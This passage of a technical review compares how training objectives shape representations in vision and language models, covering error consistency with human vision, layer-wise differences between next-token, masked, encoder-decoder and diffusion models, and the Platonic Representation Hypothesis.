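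On cue-conflict images, the CLIP models favoured shape more than the supervised ones did, by 7 and 12 percentage points. Vishniakov and colleagues left out MAE and similar self-supervised models because these behaved much like supervised models in preliminary tests. They suggest that this similarity may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet labels, which also makes internal representations more alike.

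### Do image generators make more human-like errors?

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers by finding which class name best explained each picture. They tested them on the same 17 sets of altered images as the 2021 comparison. Imagen, Google's diffusion model, set a new record for error consistency with people. On cue-conflict pictures, the generators' errors were more similar to people's, and the other models' errors were more similar to one another's.

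Imagen receives images at only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found this to be a simpler explanation for its more human-like vision than its training to generate images. They tested the explanation by blurring images before showing them to a large OpenCLIP model, without retraining it. In the table, shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, out of those that follow either shape or texture.

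| Classifier | Source | Shape bias, % | Accuracy on altered images, % | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Jaini and colleagues | 99 | 71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | Jaini and colleagues | 93 | 69 | 0.26 |
| Parti (a generator that predicts image tokens) | Jaini and colleagues | 92 | 58 | 0.23 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | Jaini and colleagues | 21 | 56 | 0.21 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | Wolff and colleagues | 60 | 78 | 0.28 |
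| OpenCLIP, images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | Wolff and colleagues | 91 | 75 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | Wolff and colleagues | 96 | 72 | 0.37 |
| People | Wolff and colleagues | 96 | 72 | 0.43 |

Blurring OpenCLIP's input images raised its error consistency with humans above Imagen's, so a generative objective isn't necessary for human-like errors. Wolff and colleagues argue that blurring works because people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to pick up much fine detail. Stable Diffusion received images at 512 by 512 pixels, so low resolution doesn't explain its strong shape bias. But its error consistency was lower than OpenCLIP's on the original images.

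Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, made a matched comparison. They trained a single type of network to both classify images and model how probable each image is. Training maximises

α · log p(image) + (1 − α) · log p(label | image)

after scaling the two terms so that they have comparable effects on the weights. They tried 11 values of α from 0 (classification only) to 1 (image modelling only), keeping the architecture and data the same within each test. Error consistency with people was highest at an intermediate value, as were five other kinds of similarity to human vision. Here the objective does affect which errors a network makes. The poor result at α = 1 is less informative for naming objects, because the objective then doesn't use labels at all.

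### How reliable is error consistency?

Many published differences in error consistency are too small to trust. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the 52 models from the 2021 comparison by repeatedly resampling the test images. People still clearly agreed with one another more than models agreed with people, but every model's 95% interval overlapped with its neighbours' intervals in the ranking. Even with 400 images, the interval for a single pair of classifiers can be about 0.2 wide, so Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images and an accuracy of around 75%.

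People also vary widely in how much they agree with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how people and models group visual elements, and found agreement scores between pairs of people from 0.150 to 0.812, with an average of 0.489. In *LAION-C* (2025), a harder test for models trained on web-scale data, scores between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

Error consistency corrects for chance agreement but still depends on accuracy. If one model is right on 95% of images and another on 75%, they must disagree on at least 20%. By chance they would agree on 72.5%, so their score can't exceed (0.80 − 0.725)/(1 − 0.725) = 0.27, even if the better model fails only where the other does. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest consistency a model can have with people on the 17 datasets is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that this limit falls towards 0 as accuracy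 approaches 100%. A model that becomes much more accurate than people will therefore look less human on this measure.

Wrong labels can also make models appear to share errors. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. If two models always named what the mislabelled images actually show, and were otherwise independent with 80% accuracy on the correctly labelled images, the wrong labels alone would give them an error consistency of 0.19. That is well below the scores of about 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found between variants of a ResNet-18, and they concluded that label errors contribute only a little.

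Which answer is treated as correct matters even more for cue-conflict images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) follows the usual practice and counts every answer other than the shape as an error. If two models answer "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin, they count as making the same mistake, although both have correctly identified the texture. A model that answers "elephant" and one that answers "clock" also count as agreeing, because the score doesn't distinguish between wrong answers.

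Shared errors don't imply shared representations either. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out when they introduced the measure that two sorting algorithms can produce the same list by different methods. The contrastive networks in the 2020 comparison also gave their answers through linear classifiers trained on labels, which could ignore anything in the representation that didn't help identify the class.

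The same representations can lead to different errors. Jaini and colleagues measured CLIP's shape bias at 80% with one text prompt per class and 57% with 80 prompts, although the image encoder was the same.

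## How do next-token, masked and encoder-decoder language models differ layer by layer?

In a next-token model, the representation of each word gradually turns into a prediction of the word after it. In a masked model, the representation first takes in the surrounding text, then becomes specific to its own word again in the top layers. The representation changes least in the encoder of a translation model. A 2019 comparison found these patterns using the same data and architecture for all three models. However, the next-token model could attend to fewer words than the other two, so the objective may not be the only cause of the differences.

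### Separating the objective from the attention mask

Most comparisons of masked and next-token models, such as those of BERT and GPT, change both the objective and the attention mask, which determines the tokens each position can draw on. Researchers usually call a model an encoder if its attention runs in both directions and a decoder if it runs only backward.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which all the text to the right is hidden. *WeDLM* (2025), a diffusion language model, reorders the text so that it can fill in masked tokens with backward-only attention, though its developers don't claim that this is equivalent to using two-way attention.

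*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) uses this kind of separation to study the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A > B" can't retrieve A when given B. It compares next-token prediction, masked language modelling with two-way attention, and a hybrid. The hybrid places a copy of the fact with A masked before the full fact, which the model learns to predict token by token. Attention is still backward-only, but the model now has to use B to predict A. Both the hybrid and masked language modelling overcame the reversal curse, so backward-only attention can't be its whole cause. According to the paper, equal performance doesn't show whether the two models use the same internal mechanism.

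*PreDiff-LM* (2026) makes the opposite comparison, keeping a masked objective and testing two attention masks from the same starting weights. Those weights come from next-token training, so the test doesn't show how the masks would compare in a model trained from scratch.

Next-token models also get more feedback from the same text. Masked models usually predict only 15% to 30% of the tokens, so next-token models make three to seven times as many predictions.

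### What happens to a word's identity with depth?

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same six-layer transformer on next-token prediction, masked prediction with 15% of tokens selected, and translation from English. The main experiments used 5.8 million English sentences, paired with German translations for the translation model. The patterns were the same with other dataset sizes, French, and different random seeds.

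To measure how much a layer reveals about the current word, Voita and colleagues collected representations of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They sorted these into 10,000 clusters and computed

I(cluster; token) = H(token) − H(token | cluster)

where H is entropy. For example, four equally common words have an entropy of 2 bits. If every cluster contains only one of the words, the mutual information is also 2 bits, and if every cluster is an even mixture of two words, it is 1 bit.

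| Training task | Text the model can attend to | Information about the current word, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The word and those before it | Falls steadily |
| Masked prediction | The whole sentence | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translation (encoder) | The whole sentence | Falls only a little |

It makes sense that the next-token model lost information about the current word, because its task at "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat" is to predict "on". Information about the next word rose with depth as information about the current one fell. The model also built up grammatical information about how a word connects to the text on its left, then lost it while forming predictions about what would come next.

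More surprisingly, a single token's representation in the masked model recovers information it had lost, which can return from other tokens through attention. Voita and colleagues describe two stages, in which the lower layers encode the context and the upper layers reconstruct the token. Information about neighbouring words peaked at the second layer. When the researchers replaced a word with a random one, information about the replacement fell with depth while information about the original rose.

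A second test, which did not use clustering, gave results that closely followed the mutual information. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, such as "is" with "are", "was" and "were", and checked how many of an occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word. The translation encoder also kept a word's position in the sentence better than the other two models.

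Voita and colleagues compared the models directly using a weighted version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Models with different objectives differed much more than models with different seeds. The masked and translation models were closer to each other than to the next-token model. The researchers suggest two explanations: both models see the whole sentence, and both have to represent the current word to reconstruct or translate it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Comparing masked prediction with translation gives better evidence about the objective, since both encoders have two-way attention.

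One difference between the models came from the way masked training corrupts its input. Rare words had an unusually strong influence on the representations of other words in the next-token model and in the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When Voita and colleagues randomly replaced 10% of the input words while training the next-token and translation models, this strong influence disappeared. A model trained with many wrong words in its input may learn not to rely on a rare word before processing its context.

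The masked model trained for 1 million steps, while the other two trained until they stopped improving, so the comparison did not control for training length. All three models were also tiny by current standards.

### Earlier comparisons of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo

Two other early papers compared existing models, which also differed in their training data. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied how much a word's representation depends on its sentence in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model that reads text in both directions. The measure was

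adjusted self-similarity = average cosine for one word in different sentences − average cosine for random words

A self-similarity near 0 means two uses of "dog" are no more alike than two unrelated words. Self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was lowest in GPT-2. This is expected if GPT-2's upper layers represent the next word, because "dog" can come before "is" in one sentence and "barked" in another.

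However, the adjustment itself partly explains the result for GPT-2's last layer. Two randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of nearly 1 there. If that average is 0.99, the adjusted score can't exceed 0.01, however similar the uses of "dog" are. In layers 2 to 8, where the average was about 0.6, the adjusted score can reach about 0.4, so it can differ more between words.

Ethayarajh also compared the representations of words in the same sentence. In BERT, these became less similar in the upper layers but usually stayed more similar than those of random words. In GPT-2, they were about as different as those of random words, which again fits a model in which each position represents a different upcoming word.

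*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared how versions of ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet (which predicts words in a random order) represent the same sentences. As measured by CKA, models from different families had fairly similar representations, especially in the lower layers. Their individual neurons did not match well, so the models may spread the same features over different neurons.

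A version of ELMo that kept ELMo's objective but replaced the recurrent network with a transformer helps to separate the effects of architecture and objective. Its layers resembled those of the other ELMo models and were more like GPT's than like BERT's or XLNet's. This suggests that the objective shapes the layers, since ELMo, like GPT, learns by predicting the next word, though it does so in each direction. But models in a family also tend to share training data, as Wu and colleagues note. Even untrained models were more similar within a family than between families, so part of the resemblance must come from the architecture.

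### Why do middle layers often beat the last one?

If the top layers of a next-token model specialize in predicting the next word, a middle layer should work better for other tasks. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, including classifying and grouping texts. On almost every task, some middle layer beat the last one, and the average improvement was between 2% and 16%. This was true of BERT as well as next-token models, so the advantage isn't specific to one objective.

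The models differed in how they compressed the text across layers. Skean and colleagues measured the entropy of each text's token representations at every layer. Like effective rank, this entropy is low when the representations vary mainly along a few directions. In Pythia, a family of next-token models, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, and the drop was larger in larger models. In BERT, entropy stayed high throughout.

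Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to next-token training. Their best evidence comes from vision models. AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, had the same drop and was most accurate in its middle layers, while DINOv2, MAE, BEiT and a supervised vision transformer became more accurate towards the last layers. The BEiT result conflicts with "Teaching Matters", which found that the eighth of BEiT's twelve layers was best for naming objects. Skean and colleagues may have used the version of BEiT that was further trained on labels.

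Other results in the same paper make the explanation less certain. Mamba is also a next-token model, but it has no attention layers and its entropy dropped less than Pythia's, so the objective alone doesn't determine the size of the drop. Of two Llama 3 versions further trained with two-way attention, one had higher entropy than the original and the other had lower, so the attention mask doesn't determine it either. Skean and colleagues used ready-made models, so none of these comparisons changes the objective alone.

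Newer decoders show a smaller benefit from middle layers. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on 24 text classification tasks. Probing a block's output at 60% of the model's depth, instead of at the end, changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points. Probing the same block just after its second normalisation step, which rescales each token's vector, gave accuracy 2.0 to 3.5 points higher than probing the last layer's output. A layer's low score can therefore depend on where in the block researchers probe it. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) adds that results from different layer studies are hard to compare because the studies measure very different things, from probe accuracy to the curvature of a sequence of tokens.

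Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared five encoders and five decoders on 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. They scored each layer by a linear probe's R², the share of variation it explains, minus the R² it reached on shuffled values. On this score, the last layer was never the best in any model. The best layer fell in the last fifth of the network in 7.4% of cases for encoders and 0.9% for decoders. Without the subtraction, the figure for encoders was 29.7%, so the size of the difference depends heavily on the measure.

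Voita and colleagues' results would predict a smaller loss in encoders, because a masked model's top layers recover the current word and a next-token model's don't. But the decoders here had at least 24 times as many parameters as the encoders and were much newer than most of them. In both kinds of model, information about a word's frequency was easiest to read in earlier layers, and information about its emotional tone or concreteness in later ones.

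### Encoders and decoders trained on the same text

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) removed most of these differences. Its Ettin models are pairs of encoders and decoders at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair shares an architecture and trains on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens, or a third of that for the largest models. The two models in a pair differ only in the objective and the attention mask. The encoders predicted 30% of the tokens for most of training and 15% at the end.

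The table also includes models that received up to 50 billion tokens of further training on the other objective. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The last column averages scores on ten tasks that researchers usually give to text generators.

| Size | Model | Retrieval, score | MNLI, % | Generative tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Encoder | 40.0 | 89.2 | 42.9 |
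| 150 million | Decoder | 37.7 | 85.6 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | Encoder | 42.2 | 91.3 | 48.2 |
| 400 million | Decoder | 39.9 | 88.2 | 53.1 |
| 400 million | Decoder, then masked training | 41.4 | 87.6 | 48.4 |
| 400 million | Encoder, then next-token training | 39.7 | 89.4 | 49.1 |
| 1 billion | Encoder | 43.4 | 91.8 | 50.7 |
| 1 billion | Decoder | 41.7 | 89.9 | 59.0 |
| 1 billion | Decoder, then masked training | 43.2 | 89.0 | 52.5 |
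| 1 billion | Encoder, then next-token training | 40.8 | 90.5 | 52.2 |

Encoders were better at retrieval and MNLI, and decoders were better at generative tasks. On MNLI, the encoder with 150 million parameters beat the decoder with 400 million. The encoders did this with fewer predictions to learn from, about 0.6 trillion over 2 trillion tokens, compared with about 2 trillion for a decoder.

The generative scores are harder to interpret because an encoder can't write text in the ordinary way. Weller and colleagues added three masked tokens to the end of the text and had the model fill in the first one repeatedly. Some of the gap may reflect this unfamiliar procedure. The gap was largest on tasks such as TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a fact from memory and the 1-billion-parameter decoder scored 29.3 to the encoder's 7.6. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 400-million-parameter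 encoder scored higher than the decoder, 35.6 to 33.6.

Weller and colleagues conclude that further training on the other objective doesn't make up for starting with the wrong one. That is clearly true on MNLI, where masked training made the two larger decoders slightly worse. In retrieval, however, masked training brought the largest decoder within 0.1 points of the encoder. The extra training was also short, about a fortieth of the original for most model sizes.

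The pairs also differed in their choice of pronouns. When Weller and colleagues had the models choose a pronoun for a person with a stated occupation, encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than decoders did. The models were trained on the same text, so the data can't explain this difference. The test format might explain it, because encoders filled in a blank while decoders compared whole sentences.

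In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues made a similar comparison with 100 billion tokens and models of up to 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model with two-way attention, using five seeds for each task, so the models differed in attention only before fine-tuning. Masked models were better at classifying texts and, by the widest margin, at finding answers in a passage. Next-token models were close behind in retrieval and matched the masked ones at labelling individual words, for example as names of people or places. The researchers suggest that labelling words depends less on context from both sides, but they didn't test this.

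Next-token models were also ahead early in training, perhaps because they learn from every token. Masked models overtook them on text classification and question answering after about a quarter of the training steps.

Both studies measured performance after fine-tuning and did not compare the models' layers. Fine-tuning can hide or compensate for differences in the original representations. The Ettin pairs would suit a layer-by-layer comparison well, because Weller and colleagues released more than 200 checkpoints along with the training data.

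### What do the two halves of an encoder-decoder hold?

There is little evidence on how encoder-decoder models differ layer by layer, and most of it comes from older models such as T5 and BART, which learn to restore damaged text. Layer-by-layer studies of recent models, such as Google's T5Gemma, are hard to find.

In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder makes the predictions, and the encoder only has to give it useful representations to attend to. That may be why Voita and colleagues' translation encoder kept so much information about each word and its position, and why its representations changed less with each layer. In the next-token and masked models, the changes didn't shrink steadily, because the top layers had to produce a word, which required large changes late in the network. This is the closest thing to a matched comparison, but it covers only the encoder of the encoder-decoder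 model, and only for translation.

The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes work by Koto and colleagues that fitted probes to both halves of encoder-decoder models. Decoder layers were less useful than encoder layers for tasks that involve understanding text, and seemed to specialise in generating it. T5 showed a similar pattern. A single loss trains both halves, so the objective can't explain the difference. The halves have different attention masks and roles, and the decoder also receives information about the input from the encoder's output, so it has less need to store that information in its own layers.

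Encoder-decoder representations can also contain information about the situation a text describes. The survey describes a study in which a linear probe could read from them the current state of things in a story, such as whether a container was empty. Changing the representation changed the text the model then generated, so the model was using this information.

*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) suggests that some apparent differences between the encoder layers of T5-small are only differences in scale. The study passed the encoder's representations to a separately trained decoder and measured how well it recovered the original text. Recovery from the fifth of six layers was 78.8%. Applying the encoder's final normalisation step to the same representations raised it to 100%, and only rescaling each token's vector raised it to 99.97%. The fifth layer's representations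 already identified the tokens, but in a form that this decoder had not been trained to decode.

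## Does a language model keep the mark of the objective it was first trained with?

Language models can keep traces of an earlier objective after switching to another, sometimes for as long as experiments have run. Researchers look for these traces by changing the objective partway through training. If two models have the same architecture, train on the same text and finish on the same objective, any difference between them beyond chance must come from the earlier part of training. The traces can be useful, as encoders that start with next-token prediction often end up better than those that have only predicted masked tokens.

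### Starting an encoder with next-token prediction

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the two objectives separately and also divided a fixed training budget between them. Their models had 610 million parameters and trained for 42,000 steps, or about 100 billion tokens. The mixed models began with next-token prediction and backward-only attention, then switched to masked prediction and two-way attention, with 40% of tokens hidden. The table gives average scores after fine-tuning, with three datasets for each task.

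| Share of steps on next-token prediction | Classifying texts | Labelling words | Finding answers in a passage | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| A quarter | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| Half | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| Three quarters | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| All | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

The model that spent a quarter of its steps on next-token prediction beat the purely masked model on all four tasks, but most of its five-point lead in finding answers came from a single dataset, on which the masked model's scores varied widely between fine-tuning seeds. Its lead in retrieval was within the margin of error. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained purely masked models that hid 20%, 30% or 50% of the tokens. The mixed model's lead over the best of these for each task was smaller, at about 0.3 points on three tasks and 2.8 points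 on finding answers.

The mixed model also learned from more predictions on the same text, about 54 billion compared with 40 billion for the purely masked model. The extra predictions may have helped, but hiding more tokens, which also adds predictions, didn't consistently improve the purely masked models.

In another experiment, one model had finished training on next-token prediction and the other on masked prediction, and both then received up to 22,000 more steps of masked prediction. The former next-token model ended slightly ahead on three of the four tasks and one point behind on finding answers. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 78.2% after 2,000 steps and 84.0% after 22,000. The model that had always used masked prediction went from 82.6% to 82.9% and then 83.3%.

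This may explain why the larger Ettin decoders, whose masked training was much shorter relative to their original training, didn't improve on MNLI.

### A detour through next-token prediction

Task scores can't show where in a model an earlier training objective left a trace. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, looked for one layer by layer. They started with ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder with 22 layers and 150 million parameters trained by masked prediction, and adapted two copies to medical text. One copy switched to next-token prediction, with attention only to earlier positions, for 10 billion tokens, then returned to masked prediction and two-way attention for 1 billion. The other used masked prediction throughout, with the same text and training schedule.

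The detour raised the average score on eight French biomedical tasks by 2.8 points, from 58.9 to 61.6 (rounded). The gain was 1.2 points in a 350-million-parameter model and between 0.3 and 0.8 points in English models. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the English encoder had less to gain because it had probably seen biomedical text already.

They then computed 1 − CKA between the two French models at each layer and compared it with a seed baseline, the same measure for two masked models trained with different seeds. In layers 0 to 7, the detour changed the representations more than nine times as much as a change of seed did, with ratios for individual layers between 5 and 44. In later layers the ratio was close to 1. Yet the overall divergence was 56.5%, not far above the seed baseline of 49.7%.

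Both results can hold because the later layers make up most of the network and differ a great deal between any two runs. If, for example, a change of seed produces a divergence of 2% in each of the eight lowest layers and 77% in each of the other 14, the average is 49.7%. If the detour raises the divergence in the low layers to 20% and doesn't change the rest, the average rises only to 56.3%. The ninefold change is therefore large relative to an unusually small baseline. The baseline is small because there is little to make the lowest layers differ between two runs that start from the same weights and train on the same text in the same order.

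The change persisted after training returned to masked prediction. Divergence reached 56.5% after 1.5 billion tokens of masked training and varied by only 0.6 points over the next 8 billion. By then, the return to masked prediction had lasted almost as long as the training with the other objective.

To test whether the low layers were responsible for the better scores, Touchent and de la Clergerie froze some of the weights during one phase of training:

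| Training | Layers frozen | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Masked throughout | None | 58.9 |
| Detour | None | 61.6 |
| Detour | 0 to 7, during next-token prediction | 59.3 |
| Detour | 8 to 14, during next-token prediction | 61.2 |
| Detour | 0 to 7, during the return to masked prediction | 61.2 |

Freezing the low layers during next-token prediction removed most of the gain, and the remaining 0.4 points could be chance (p = 0.25). Freezing the middle layers had little effect. This is good evidence that the gain depends on changes in the low layers, but the experiments don't include a purely masked model with its low layers frozen. If adapting to medical text always requires changing these layers, freezing them would have harmed that model too.

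Copying the detour model's low layers into the masked model didn't transfer the benefit. On one classification task, a linear probe scored 39.9 on the detour model and 32.8 on the masked one. Copying layers 0 to 7 from the detour model lowered the masked model's score to 31.9, while copying layers 8 to 14 raised it to 35.3. The layers had apparently adapted to one another during training, so no single group contained the whole improvement.

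Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that next-token prediction leaves such a lasting change because it gives denser feedback, whereas the return to masked prediction trains the model on only 15% of the tokens. They also tried the reverse detour on Gemma 3, a next-token model with 270 million parameters. After 10 billion tokens of masked prediction and 1 billion of next-token prediction, divergence was only 26.3%, compared with 67.2% for the larger French encoder. This difference fits the explanation, but the two models also differ in language, architecture and original training data.

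### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model also learns to fill in hidden tokens, but the share hidden can be anything from none to all of the text. It generates text by starting with only masks and filling them in over several steps. LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained this way from scratch. Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a next-token model, and was then trained with the diffusion objective.

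Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much each layer of these three models changes a token's representation:

similarity = cos(h_ℓ, h_ℓ₊₁)

where h_ℓ is the representation after layer ℓ. A value of 1 means that the next layer leaves its direction unchanged. In LLaDA, similarity stayed above 0.95 through layers 1 to 13 and fell later. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and Dream's values followed Qwen2.5's closely at all depths. Dream and Qwen2.5 also changed their representations substantially from one token to the next at every depth, whereas LLaDA did so mainly in its later layers.

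If a layer changes little, a model should be able to do without it. Goel and colleagues skipped the layers with the highest similarity, never two in a row, passing the representation on unchanged. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept, averaged over four mathematics and programming tests.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA, % | Qwen2.5, % | Dream (base), % | Dream (instruction-tuned), % |
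|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 85 | 78 | 85 |
| 4 | 93 | 43 | 65 | 29 |
| 6 | 92 | 5 | 17 | 4 |

LLaDA has 32 layers and Qwen2.5 has 28, so skipping six removes a slightly larger share of Qwen2.5, but this can't account for such a large gap. Goel and colleagues also suggest that diffusion training partly reorganised Dream, because its base version lost accuracy more slowly than Qwen2.5 did. The evidence for this is weak, because their Qwen2.5 was instruction-tuned, and the instruction-tuned Dream lost accuracy at least as fast as Qwen2.5.

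### Why do LLaDA's early layers look so alike?

LLaDA, a diffusion language model, depends far more on a single channel than Llama 3.1, a next-token model with a nearly identical architecture. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that represents each token. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found one channel that stays extremely active for every token through the first half of LLaDA and can be five times as large as the next largest. Setting it to zero reduced accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 0%, and the model repeated words such as "buy" endlessly. Removing the largest channel from Llama 3.1 reduced accuracy by four percentage points.

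Such a channel can make cosine similarity misleadingly high. For example, the representations (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3) have a similarity of about 0.92, but without the first number their similarity is 0. When Conzelmann and colleagues left out LLaDA's dominant channel, its layers became less similar to each other, but they were still more alike than Llama's. The layer-skipping results also suggest that some of the redundancy is real.

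LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Llama learned from different data, and both teams knew of only one large diffusion model trained from scratch. To test the objective more directly, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Average similarity among the first four layers was higher in the diffusion model (0.877) than in the next-token model (0.818). Among the last four layers, it was lower in the diffusion model (0.787) than in the next-token model (0.829). These differences are much smaller than in the large models, and the dominant channel was absent, which Conzelmann and colleagues expected at this size. The two small models also differed in their attention masks as well as their objectives.

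These measurements all compare layers within one model. Two models could change their representations by the same amount at each layer and still represent the text differently, so Dream's resemblance to Qwen2.5 is not direct evidence that they share features. Dream may also have retained something specific to next-token prediction, or it may only have stayed close to its starting weights. Testing a diffusion model that started from a masked encoder would help distinguish these explanations.

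Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, convert a next-token model to diffusion while preserving its original representations. They add a loss that keeps each layer's representations close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. They take the method's success to suggest that representations of language are universal, whatever order a model generates words in. The result does suggest that a diffusion model can work well with representations learned by next-token prediction. But LLaDA's different structure gives reason to doubt that diffusion training would produce the same representations on its own.

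### Turning decoders into encoders

Engineers regularly use what a model keeps from next-token training. *LLM2Vec* (2024) turns a decoder into an encoder by enabling two-way attention, training the model on masked prediction, and then using contrastive learning on unlabelled text. With Mistral-7B, this method achieved the best results at the time among unsupervised methods on MTEB, a collection of tests for text representations.

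According to finisky's blog post on *LLM2Vec*, just switching on two-way attention made LLaMA's representations almost unrelated to the originals, with cosine similarities near zero, while Mistral's stayed close to 1. *LLM2Vec* speculates that Mistral's developers had already used some two-way attention in training. Their recipe isn't public, so a model described as a next-token predictor may not have been trained only that way.

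Google's Gemma Encoder leaves out the masked stage. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) switched Gemma 2 to two-way attention only during fine-tuning. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, this raised the average score from 88.6 to 89.4 for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.4 to 90.9 for the 9-billion-parameter one. The baseline is the best backward-only version, which used the last token's representation. A backward-only version that averaged over all tokens scored only 84.5 and 87.5, presumably because the representations of earlier tokens draw on only part of the text.

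*BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, found more benefit in the masked stage. In small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, two-way attention alone gave mixed results. Adding 10 billion tokens of masked-prediction training raised scores on every task, with gains of 9.0 and 8.4 points on judging the quality of summaries.

After 30 billion tokens of masked prediction, Gemma 3's weights still had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals, and Qwen3's had 0.97. Boizard and colleagues recovered skills that the models had partly lost, such as handling Arabic or code, by averaging the old and new weights, and the models kept the benefits of two-way attention. Averaging normally fails for networks trained from different random weights, because their neurons don't correspond. The converted encoders therefore seem to be modified versions of the original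 decoders, though similar weights don't guarantee similar representations.

### What does the order of training change?

The final objective alone doesn't determine what a model learns. Touchent and de la Clergerie's two encoders started from the same weights, read the same text and finished on masked prediction, so the lasting difference between them must come from the detour. It can't come from their initial training, as it might in Dream. But the detour changed both the objective and the attention mask, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

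The order of training objectives can also affect how well a model learns the later one. *UNIFUSION* (2026) converted a small GPT-2 to two forms of diffusion, one that hides tokens (masking) and one that replaces them with random tokens. Training directly on random replacement worked about as well as training on masking first. Training on random replacement before masking produced much worse text under the same training budget. This suggests that the effect of an intermediate objective depends on the order, although the comparison measured text quality, not representations.

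For encoders, the evidence favours starting with next-token prediction and then allowing enough masked training. How much is enough depends on the starting model. Touchent and de la Clergerie's encoder had already learned masked prediction before it was switched to next-token prediction, and it needed only a tenth as long on masked training afterwards as it had spent on next-token prediction. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' decoder was still improving on MNLI after 22,000 steps of masked training.

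## Do more capable models converge whatever their objective?

The more capable two models are, the more they tend to represent the same inputs as similar, even when one processes images and the other text. Researchers disagree about whether this match extends to the distances between inputs, and whether it would hold for a denser set of test images. Most of the evidence comes from existing models that differ in training data as well as objective, so it can't show that the objective stops mattering at scale.

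### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different kinds of input are converging on one representation. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Here images and sentences are the shadows, and the shared representation would be a statistical model of the world that produces them.

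Their first test compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. They grouped the models by performance on transfer tasks, then used photographs of places to measure neighbour overlap within each group. Overlap was higher in the groups that performed better.

The second test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, and counted how many matched. Language models that predicted text better had higher overlap, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment. Overlap with language models was higher for CLIP, which was trained on captions, than for vision models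 trained without them, and it fell when CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, so training still made a difference.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on broader data have less room to differ. Second, if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to get close to it. Third, networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly. The second argument applies across different objectives only if their losses have similar minima.

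For some contrastive losses, they derived what the shared representation would be. The dot product between the representations of a and b approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

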